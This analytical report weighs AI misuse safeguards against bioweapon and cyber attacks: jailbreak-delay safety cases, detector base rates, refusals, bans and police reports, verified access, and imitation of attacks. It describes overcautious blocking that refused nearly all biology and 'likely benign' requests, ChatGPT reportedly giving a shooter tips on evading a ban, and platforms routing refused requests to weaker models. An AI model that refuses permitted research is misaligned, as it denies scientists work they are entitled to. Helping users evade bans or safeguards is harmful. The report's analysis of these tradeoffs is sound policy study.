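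The safety case also assumes that the developer keeps its safeguards switched on. Its evidence is the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. This evidence doesn't cover the developer's own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, nearly four times as long as the lag in the simulation. The gap affected contractors, a far smaller group than the public, but Anthropic had written in 2025 that it would consider a failure of its output classifiers somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such failures to be rare.

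### When the number of attempts changes

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, fixed in number and spread evenly over the year. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by using cautious inputs.

Attackers who share jailbreaks don't succeed independently, but this doesn't change expected harm if each attacker's estimated chance of success already accounts for sharing. A red team whose members work separately won't capture the effect of sharing, so Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers search the internet for other people's methods throughout the model's release. Dependence would still matter if simultaneous attacks overwhelmed hospitals, because each successful attack would then do more damage.

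Assuming a fixed number of attempts is a more serious weakness. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt without AI, each with a 0.2% chance of killing 10,000 people, for 2,000 expected deaths a year. Then a capable model is released, and twice as many people try because they expect it to help. Even if safeguards hold everyone's chance of success at 0.2%, expected deaths rise to 4,000, and the increase is double a limit of 1,000 added deaths. Righetti's main scenario includes such a doubling for everyone except trained biologists. A successful attack might also inspire others.

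The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. News of the jailbreak could easily prompt some attempts, just when the safeguards are weakest. Developers could increase *a* after the simulated jailbreak and check whether their response is still fast enough.

### Costs other than time

In the model, AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, which leaves out people who stop at the first refusal or warning. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of when to release open-weight models, instead treats default safeguards as deterring a fixed share of opportunistic misuse rather than slowing everyone down, because sophisticated users can remove them. In that analysis, safeguards are worthwhile if the benefit of deterring this misuse, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the extra trouble for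 defenders and the other benefits lost.

A developer could combine the two approaches. If refusals and the threat of a ban made half of would-be attackers give up immediately, delay would need to provide only a fivefold cut to meet the tenfold target, so 12 months of delay would be enough instead of 27. But the people who leave at the first refusal would probably have given up soon anyway. Few of them would have completed three months of work, so their departure might prevent hardly any attacks.

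The model also leaves out the fear of arrest, and it includes money only in its definition of a novice. Someone might buy in a day a jailbreak that would have taken months to find, so a developer has to convert the price into time or set a separate limit on what a jailbreak may cost. The formula also uses the same *D* with and without the AI, although *D* should be higher with the AI if it helps attackers make a deadlier weapon.

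### Attacks that need only a few answers

The method suits attacks that require many answers over a long period. Anthropic expects novices working on a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If it takes three hours to get each answer past the safeguards, 60 answers take 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work. An attack that needs three answers takes only nine hours, which would deter almost nobody. Making the safeguards ten times harder to defeat would add only about two weeks of full-time work to that shorter attack.

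Anthropic acknowledges that novices might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thinks people with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from continued advice, but says it is less confident in its safeguards if that is wrong. Specialists pose the same problem because they may need help with only one or two steps. Against people who need so little help, a developer needs safeguards that block nearly every harmful answer, and the relevant measure is how often one gets through.

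Some attacks are also too quick for any planned response. Clymer and colleagues say that a response that takes a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. Cyberattacks can be this fast. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks allows for this by letting reviewers raise the severity above the calculated score when no fix is likely soon, or when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. A severity scale can flag a jailbreak that the time-based model would treat as minor, but it can't be used to calculate whether expected harm is under a limit.

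Threats with many routes to harm are also difficult to test, because no set of test requests can cover every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as those closest to harmless work. If red teamers can't get help with those tasks, they probably can't get help with the rest.

### Has any developer used it?

No developer appears to have published a complete calculation of this kind. The AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, presents it as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it. In its safeguards report, published the same month, Anthropic rejected a numerical target as "difficult to identify" because the risk can't be grounded in solid real-world statistics. The company instead required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm.

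The company's reasoning nevertheless has much in common with the model. The company considers how many answers an attacker needs, how long a jailbreak takes to find and how soon the company can respond. Its February 2026 report cites Righetti's work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, and rates the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company also watches for changes in the number of potential attackers, which corresponds to *a*, and in how long they need access to a model, which corresponds to the time an attack takes.

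Developers may be able to improve on the public estimates of *a*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Such cases can only set a minimum, since they exclude everyone the company missed.

As Anthropic says, nobody can calculate the risk with confidence, and a single target would mean little when the targets range from six months to 22 years. A published range would still be more useful than "significant obstacles", because outsiders could see which assumptions the company's decision depends on and check whether its red-team results fall short of even the lowest target.

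## How does the large majority of harmless users affect the safeguards?

Nearly everyone who asks an AI model about viruses, poisons or software flaws has a harmless reason. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector flags many harmless people for each attacker it catches. A developer can accept these false alarms if it only refuses the request, but far less easily if it bans the user or calls the police.

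### The base-rate problem

A base rate is how common something is in a population before anyone looks at the evidence about a particular case. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let *b* be the share of users who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious users that a detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless users that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is:

*s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))*

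In a hypothetical case, ten million people ask sensitive biology questions in a year, and ten of them are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of the malicious users and only 0.1% of the rest would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, so a flagged person would have about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes malice nearly a thousand times more likely, but the chance remains low because only one in a million of these users is malicious.

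The table shows what happens if the developer adds a second check of the same quality and acts only against people whom both checks flag, or if the number of attackers changes.

| Case | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 9.8 | 10 | about 50% |
| Two checks, the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
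| One check, ten times as many attackers | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One check, thirty times fewer attackers | 0.33 | 10,000 | 0.003% |

A second check would solve most of the problem if its errors were independent of the first check's, but they rarely are. For example, a virologist's question about how a virus spreads is likely to trigger both checks for the same reason.

Checking requests in two stages can still help a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic tested on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block any. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a more careful second check, which cleared about 99% of what it received. The system would therefore have refused only 0.05% of the traffic. Nobody knows how many of the requests were malicious, so the trial measured the burden on harmless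 users much better than the number of attackers who would have got through.

### Refusals, bans and police reports

The detector in the example flags about 1,000 harmless people for every attacker, so the right response depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each refusal wastes ten minutes, the detector wastes about 170 hours for each attacker it stops, which seems a small loss if it obstructs a possible mass murderer. Banning everyone flagged would take away accounts that some people use for work every day. Sending police to visit them would frighten innocent people and occupy officers who could be following better leads.

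OpenAI gives similar reasons for being cautious about reporting users to the police. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company says that unannounced police visits can be distressing and that over-reporting raises privacy concerns. It refers users to the police only if their activity indicates "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

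A developer can have a person review each flagged account before banning or reporting it. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,000 accounts would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time employees, so the cost is manageable. Judging the accounts correctly is harder, because a reviewer often can't tell a harmless biologist from a dangerous one by reading what they wrote.

### Why wording rarely reveals intent

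The answers to dual-use questions have both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker would word a question identically, no classifier can tell them apart from the wording alone.

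Attackers also have good reason to sound like researchers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on detecting misuse, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon and kill everybody.

Klein was discussing the five cases behind Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that it had blocked scientists from using Claude. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution behind the application. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

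Anthropic banned the accounts without claiming that the scientists meant harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. The company suspected that the people in each case had links to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer its services, or had deliberately hidden their identities and locations. It could therefore ban them without guessing their intentions.

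The same difficulty arises in cybersecurity, where a professional hired to test a company's defences does much the same work as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a chatbot usually doesn't have this information.

### How often safeguards stop harmless requests

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous science. Specialists face much higher refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports that this version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. If specialist chemistry made up one request in a thousand, blocking a quarter of those requests would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall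 refusal rate.

Some of these false alarms come from the classifier's limited ability to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. Larger classifiers flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions and were equally hard to defeat, so better technology should reduce these errors. It can't remove the false alarms that occur when harmless and malicious users ask the same question.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much stricter safeguards. They switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early company data reported by Tech Jack Solutions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%. But scientists again bore a heavier burden than the average user. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored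 93% on GPQA Diamond, a version of the graduate-level test. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 56%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are "likely benign". It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

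When attackers are rare, a wide margin can inconvenience a very large number of harmless users for each additional attacker it stops. Suppose that widening the margin in the earlier example raised the share of attackers caught from 99% to 99.9% and the share of harmless users flagged from 0.1% to 2%. The developer would stop one more attacker every 11 years and inconvenience an extra 190,000 people every year.

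Soon after Fable 5's release, Anthropic tightened its cyber classifier further. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded by placing export controls on the model. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by its own account the technique offered attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

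Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. For the August update, which removed most of these blocks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in more detail which harmless uses are exempt. It says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

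### What over-blocking costs

Someone who wants a blood test explained can usually manage with a weaker model's answer, but professional biologists lose much more when they have to rely on one. Anthropic says that even after the August update, Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

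Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence. The biologist fears these claims will lead governments to impose similar restrictions on every model and hold back new treatments. The post was written in the weeks when Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology, including undergraduate coursework and questions about people's own health. The August update addressed much of that complaint.

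Over-blocking can also increase the harm from an attack by slowing the people who work on defenses. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. A safeguard that delays a vaccine or a better test for a virus could make a successful attack deadlier while lowering the chance that an attack succeeds.

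A false alarm harms users more if they don't know it happened. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with developing AI models. It later made them visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Visible refusals let harmless users rephrase the question or go elsewhere, though they also show attackers which attempts failed.

### Verified access for professionals

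Developers can reduce false alarms by giving professionals a separate route, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for life scientists. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves its life-sciences models for organisations that do legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a second tier that gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models, for which they must provide details about themselves and what they plan to do.

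If 8,000 of the 10,000 harmless people in the earlier example were professionals who obtained verified access, the classifier for everyone else would flag only 2,000 harmless people. The chance that a flagged person was malicious would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. The developer could also make the public model stricter, since fewer of the remaining users would have a good reason to ask.

A credentials check does not stop a malicious insider with real credentials, and on Righetti's figures, trained biologists are the most likely both to attempt an attack and to succeed. His point estimates imply that giving 100,000 verified biologists a model without safeguards would add about 2,000 deaths a year, twice the illustrative limit used earlier, even though they would make only one attempt in 33 years at his rates. Verified users should therefore still face some safeguards, including monitoring.

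The users in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed included scientists at real institutions, so a badge or university address would not have shown whether their work was dangerous. Verification also leaves out some harmless people, because programmes for organisations favour large companies and well-known laboratories over independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons for their questions.

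### Identity checks

Identity checks help enforce bans and may deter people who would misuse an anonymous account, but they reveal little about what a person with a clean record intends to do.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that determined users can often get around these checks. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the chikungunya application reached Claude through an intermediary platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected requests, the platform redirected them to models with weaker safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network, the operator regained access with new identities.

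An identity check also verifies the account's owner, who may not be the person using it. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a company's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Developers may know less about their customers than outsiders assume. When the export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

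### Judging an account's whole history

Many flags on one account can be strong evidence of misuse, even though a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, independently of one another. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests a year then has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so banning people for one flag would ban far too many harmless users. Only about one such user in 5,800 would get five or more flags in a year.

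An attacker who needs 60 dangerous answers, and whose jailbreak reduces the chance of a flag to 20% per request, would collect about 12 flags. A rule that acted on the fifth flag would catch this attacker more than 99% of the time, even though the classifier misses most of the attacker's requests. The rule would also catch about 1,700 of ten million harmless users, compared with 10,000 for the single check in the first example.

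The rule works much less well for specialists because false alarms cluster among them. At the 26% false-alarm rate for graduate-level chemistry questions, more than half of the chemists who asked 20 would reach five flags. A history of suspicious requests therefore distinguishes attackers from the general public far better than from scientists.

Developers already use account histories to detect misuse. Anthropic says it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Outsiders do not know how many of those bans were mistakes or how many attackers Anthropic missed, so they cannot judge how well the method works. The method fails when an attacker opens a new account or divides the work among several models.

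Developers can restrict moderately suspicious users without banning them. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic limited suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. In one of the five cases, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safety classifiers blocked access to the more capable models. Anthropic estimated that the researcher received limited help. If the researcher was harmless, the restriction disrupted their work less than a ban would have.

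### An account that OpenAI flagged before an attack

The Tumbler Ridge school shooting is the best-documented case in which a developer had flagged an account before its owner attacked. OpenAI's automated review flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. About a dozen employees then debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned the account instead. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports the company as saying it had found no credible or imminent planning.

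The ban may have achieved little. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation that found ChatGPT had given the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

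There were other warning signs outside OpenAI. Police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and the shooter had created a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on Roblox. Many people have similar histories and never hurt anyone, so these signs are much stronger evidence together than alone. They came from separate sources, whose errors were probably less correlated than those of two classifiers reading the same chat. A report to the police would have given somebody the chance to combine them.

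To judge whether the threshold for reporting users was too high, outsiders would need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and how many of their owners went on to attack anyone, because one terrible miss can't show that it was. Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026) reports that the Canadian government has considered setting rules for when AI companies must report threats, while OpenAI warns of "unintended consequences from overly broad referrals". A legal duty to report would be easier to design if companies had to publish those numbers.

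### Does severity justify burdening everyone?

Anthropic defends its broad biology blocks by pointing out that misuse could be catastrophic. Critics reply that almost none of the people it blocks pose any danger. Both are right, and which point should carry more weight depends on how much is lost each time Anthropic blocks a harmless user.

Suppose that a model's help adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of causing an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which is somewhat less than Righetti's main AI scenario implies. If the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere, refusing it prevents 2,500 expected deaths. The detector in the first example would then prevent about 25,000 expected deaths a year and raise 10,000 false alarms. Even if attackers were thirty times rarer, it would prevent one expected death for every 12 people it wrongly refused. The rarity of attackers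 is therefore a poor argument against such refusals if each mistaken one wastes only ten minutes of a user's time.

The large majority of harmless users is a better argument against a wide safety margin. The wider margin described earlier would prevent one expected death for every 840 or so extra false alarms, or one for every 25,000 if attackers were thirty times rarer. At ten minutes each, 25,000 false alarms add up to about two years of one person's work, which is still a small loss compared with a life. If each one delayed a researcher by a week, they would add up to about 500 years of scientific work. The severity of an attack can justify minor inconvenience for millions of people much more easily than it can justify shutting out working scientists, so a developer that keeps a wide margin has a strong reason to make verified access quick and widely available.

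The same arithmetic does not by itself justify 10,000 police visits. Refusing help has already prevented the deaths that the model's help would have added, and a visit prevents more only if the officer can recognise the attacker. An officer who asks a virologist about a question on viruses will usually confirm the person's profession but not learn whether they plan an attack.

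## Could a first AI-enabled attack produce more attackers?

In most of the calculations so far, an attack doesn't change the number of attackers. Clymer and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed number of independent attempts. But a successful attack could prompt people who already want to kill to imitate it, and could convince people who had thought the method hopeless that it works.

Researchers have studied imitation mainly in acts that are easy to copy, such as shootings and suicides. There is no direct evidence on how people would react to proof that one person can cause an epidemic, because no lone attacker is known to have done it.

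### How imitation adds up

Seismologists use self-exciting models to describe earthquakes, each of which makes aftershocks more likely for a while. Applied to attacks, the model is:

*rate of attacks now = μ + the sum of the boosts from all earlier attacks*

Here μ is the background rate, the rate of attacks that would happen without any example to follow. Each attack raises the rate by an amount that fades with time. Let *n* be the average number of further attacks that one attack directly inspires. Those attacks inspire *n*² more on average, and so on, so each background attack leads to an average of 1 + *n* + *n*² + … attacks, counting itself. If *n* is below one, the sum is 1/(1 − *n*).

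| *n* | Total attacks, as a multiple of the background rate | Further attacks expected after each background attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 or more | no stable level | no limit |

A small error in estimating *n* changes the expected number of attacks much more when *n* is near one than when it is small. Raising *n* from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, doubles the total. At *n* = 1 the series no longer converges, and the expected number of attacks keeps growing until willing attackers run out or somebody makes the attacks harder.

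Applying the formula to a rate that already includes imitators would count them twice. A count of past mass shootings, for instance, includes any that earlier shootings inspired, so it shouldn't be multiplied by 1.43. The multiplier is useful for a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet and so has no imitators.

### What the shooting studies found

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, tested whether a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, fitted the dates of American attacks better than a background rate alone. The data covered 232 killings with at least four victims between 2006 and 2013, and 188 school shootings between 1998 and 2013. The background rate followed long-term trends and, where needed to fit the data, varied by season or day of the week.

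They estimated that each mass killing with firearms inspired 0.30 more (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56), and that the effect lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings the figure was 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42), and the effect lasted about as long. By the formula, imitation would raise the number of mass killings with firearms to 1.43 times the background rate (range 1.14 to 2.27). Events close together in time were not especially close geographically, which one would expect if national news coverage spread the idea.

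Towers and colleagues found no significant effect for shootings in which at least three people were hit but no more than three died. They suggest that these shootings are too common to attract the same attention. But the estimate was 0.28, nearly the same as for the deadlier attacks. Its interval ran from zero to 0.62, so the data are compatible with no imitation or with more than they found elsewhere.

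Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, estimated from the data how the effect fades instead of assuming a curve. Across four collections of American shootings, they estimated that each shooting triggered an average of 0.46 to 0.90 more, which would bring the total to between 1.8 and 10 times the background rate. If the highest estimate were right, about nine in ten shootings in that collection would be imitations.

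That is hard to believe, partly because the timing varies so much between collections. In the largest, 90% of the inspired shootings came within two weeks, but in the smallest, 98% came later than that. The collections define a mass shooting differently, and the largest also includes gang violence, where one shooting may lead to another through revenge. The model also assumes a constant background rate. If shootings become more common for some other reason, its estimate of imitation can be too high. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a changing background rate might work better.

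### Studies that found no imitation

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek studied the same 232 killings as Towers and colleagues but, unlike them, found no sign of contagion within 14 days when they compared the real dates with 500 sets of random ones. They allowed that copycat effects might exist over longer periods.

Their test may have been too weak to detect contagion. In a reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) calculated that 69% of killings would fall within 14 days of the previous one if the dates were random, and 71% if contagion were as strong as they had estimated. Among 232 killings, that is a difference of about five, while chance alone would typically move the count by about seven.

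King and Jacobson, in *Random Acts of Violence?*, looked at 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016 and found them evenly spread over the decade, though this doesn't rule out brief bursts of imitation. A bigger problem for the contagion theory is that, within each type of killing, such as family or public killings, the time since the last one didn't seem to help predict when the next would come.

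The criminologist James Alan Fox argues that events can cluster without imitation. He told The Trace (2023) that school shootings happen only when school is in session and that economic conditions could also affect their timing. Towers and colleagues had adjusted for season in the school data, so the calendar can't easily explain their result, but no adjustment can account for every outside cause.

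*The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) found that mass public shootings greatly increase news coverage, but that coverage has little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term. These results appear to rule out strong self-excitation, which counts against the figure of 0.90 more than against 0.30. An earlier analysis, *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, found a significant effect of online coverage, but it considered only the most recent shooting before each event.

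Some attackers copy particular predecessors, whether or not the overall rate of attacks rises. The case study *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes several who praised the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018. One, who attacked a synagogue in California six months later, mentioned him five times in a manifesto. Another, who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022, wrote the Pittsburgh attacker's name on his gun. Nobody can say whether these men would have attacked anyway. If the Pittsburgh attacker's example did influence them, it did so over months and years, so a study that looks for clusters within two weeks would miss it.

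Together, the studies suggest a modest short-term effect at most, perhaps *n* = 0.3 or less. They also suggest a longer-term effect, which nobody has measured well.

It is also hard to tell whether attacks involving chatbots have inspired others. Several such plots followed the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025, but chatbots were becoming much more popular at the time. The plotters may have used chatbots only because they already used them for other things.

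### The copied acts were easy

In the United States, a person inspired by a mass shooting can often act on the impulse quickly. Towers and colleagues cite a finding that two thirds of school shooters got their guns from their own home or a relative's. They also found more mass killings with firearms in states where more people own guns.

Suicide also requires little skill, and the means are often close at hand. Righetti cites research that linked the release of the television series *13 Reasons Why* to a rise in suicides among young people. The CDC's *Background and Rationale* (2024), guidance from the American public-health agency, describes "mass clusters", in which suicides rise over a short period across a wide area. It cautions that the causes of suicide clusters are not well understood.

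The anthrax letters of 2001 are the closest case to a biological attack by a lone individual that others could copy. In the following weeks, American police and laboratories dealt with thousands of hoaxes and false alarms. One man posted hundreds of letters containing harmless powder to abortion clinics. The anthrax letters plainly gave people the idea, and many sent hoaxes, which need only an envelope and some powder. But no comparable series of real attacks followed, because almost nobody had the anthrax to carry one out.

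An epidemic weapon is harder still. On Righetti's point estimates, about 0.3% of serious attempts end in the release of a virus, or 1.1% in his main AI scenario. A release would therefore have to inspire about 98 serious attempts without AI, or 28 with it, to produce 0.3 further releases. If it inspired only 0.3 attempts, *n* would be about 0.001 without AI and 0.003 with it, so imitation would hardly matter.

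The comparison with shootings isn't exact. Those studies count only completed attacks, so they miss people who were inspired to plan one but gave up. An attack that killed millions would also attract far more attention than any shooting. Twenty-eight attempts is a lot, but it is conceivable, given that Righetti's AI scenario already implies about five a year. If they all came soon after the first attack, they would add about as much risk as five ordinary years in that scenario.

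AI can therefore raise *n* even if it doesn't inspire anybody, because it helps a larger share of imitators succeed. Safeguards that halve imitators' chance of success also halve *n*.

Instructions seem to matter more for some crimes than for others. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarises work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found copycat crime more common where the media supply usable instructions, as with property crime. It is rarer in violence that expresses anger or hatred, where people mostly lack the motive. Both limits could apply to an epidemic attack. Few people want to carry one out, and those people have also lacked usable instructions, which a capable model without safeguards might supply.

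### When people learn that a method works

Proof that an attack is possible could increase the number of attempts without making anyone more violent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to cause an epidemic if it were easy. Five of them would try if they thought the chance of success was 0.1%, and 150 would try if they thought it was 10%. A widely reported success that raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% would lead to thirty times as many attempts.

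This effect could also last much longer than imitation. Towers and colleagues found that the boost for shootings faded in about two weeks. But people won't forget that a method works, so the extra attempts could continue until new defences made the method look hopeless again.

The number of new attackers depends on how likely people believe an attack is to succeed, and they could be wrong. If the true chance were still 0.1%, most of the new attackers would fail. The danger is greatest when AI makes an attack easier and people know it, because the increase in attempts multiplies with the increase in each attempt's chance of success. The table compares Righetti's results for science graduates, given earlier, with the deaths that graduates alone would cause on his point estimates.

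| Change for science graduates | Total deaths a year in Righetti's simulations | Deaths caused by graduates, point estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,000 | 800 |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 10% | under 10,000 | 7,800 |
| Attempts rise from 0.03 to 1 per million a year | under 33,000 | 26,000 |
| Both | over 100,000 | 260,000 |

In the last column, the two changes add about 7,000 and 25,000 deaths separately but about 259,000 together, eight times the sum. Estimating AI's effects on ability and motivation separately and adding the results would therefore miss most of the danger.

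One attempt per million would mean 20 science graduates a year working seriously on an epidemic weapon, 33 times as many as in Righetti's baseline. Imitation of the kind seen after shootings could not produce such an increase, because *n* would have to be 0.97. If the increase happened, it would probably be because many people had changed their minds about whether the method works. Righetti's own AI scenario has a much smaller increase, with only a doubling of attempts by non-biologists.

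A successful attack could also make later attackers more patient. Righetti assumes that people in every group persist equally long, but suggests that those who expect to succeed might make more attempts. In the earlier example, stretching a three-month attack to 30 months cut the risk tenfold because only half of the remaining attackers continued each time the attack's length doubled. If a successful attack raised that share to 70%, the same delay would cut the risk only about threefold.

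### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, so publicity about a dangerous virus may not be enough to inspire attacks. But the pandemic didn't show that one person could cause such a disaster on purpose. It also killed people on every side, which may have reminded organised groups why they avoid contagious weapons. Righetti notes that lone attackers may react differently, and they are the people AI is most likely to help. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about jihadist groups than about whether a successful attack would inspire individuals.

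If nobody knew that an epidemic was deliberate, other people would have little to imitate. Investigators might take years to trace the virus's origin, as the dispute over COVID-19 shows, and longer to find out whether the attacker had used AI. But an attacker who wanted attention would probably claim responsibility, and investigators might recover the attacker's conversations with a chatbot.

Governments also tighten controls after an attack. Japan outlawed making and possessing sarin about a month after the Tokyo subway attack. After the anthrax letters, the United States required laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register, and people who handle those pathogens to pass background checks. DNA screening is an obvious candidate for the next such law, since it was still largely voluntary when Righetti wrote in 2025. If new controls halved the share of attackers who get past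 the practical obstacles, they would offset a doubling of attempts.

That response is most reassuring for attacks that kill a few people at a time. By one count that Righetti cites, biological attacks killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. He estimates that reaching 1,000 deaths a year without an epidemic would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people. He thinks this is unlikely, especially once society has reacted to the first few attacks. The response is much less reassuring for an epidemic, because the first attack could kill millions before any new law took effect.

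A failed attack could discourage others. Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily and still failed to make effective biological weapons, which gives others little reason to try the same method. If the first person to try with AI's help fails just as badly, and the public hears about it, fewer people may follow.

### Preparing safeguards for a sudden increase

A developer that sets its safeguards for today's number of attackers leaves no margin for an increase. In the earlier example of a three-month attack, cutting risk tenfold required a delay of 27 months. If attempts rose to 1.43 times their old level, as with *n* = 0.3, keeping expected harm under the same limit would require a delay of 40 months. The delay would have to be 57 months if attempts doubled and 147 months if they rose fivefold.

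It therefore makes sense for safeguards to have some spare margin before a first attack, because nobody will have time to develop better ones afterwards. But probably no developer could achieve or test a margin large enough for a fivefold increase in attackers, and such a margin would burden harmless users for years in preparation for something that may never happen. For increases larger than the spare margin can cover, a developer needs stricter settings that it has already built and tested and can switch on at short notice.

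Tightening safeguards after a first attack could work well because imitators would need time. Someone inspired by a shooting may act within days, but making a virus takes at least a month and usually far longer. A developer could therefore tighten its safeguards within a week, before most imitators had made much progress. It should start with the method the first attacker used to get past the safeguards, since imitators are likely to try that first. Open-weight models need more of their safety margin built in before release, because developers can't tighten their safeguards afterwards.

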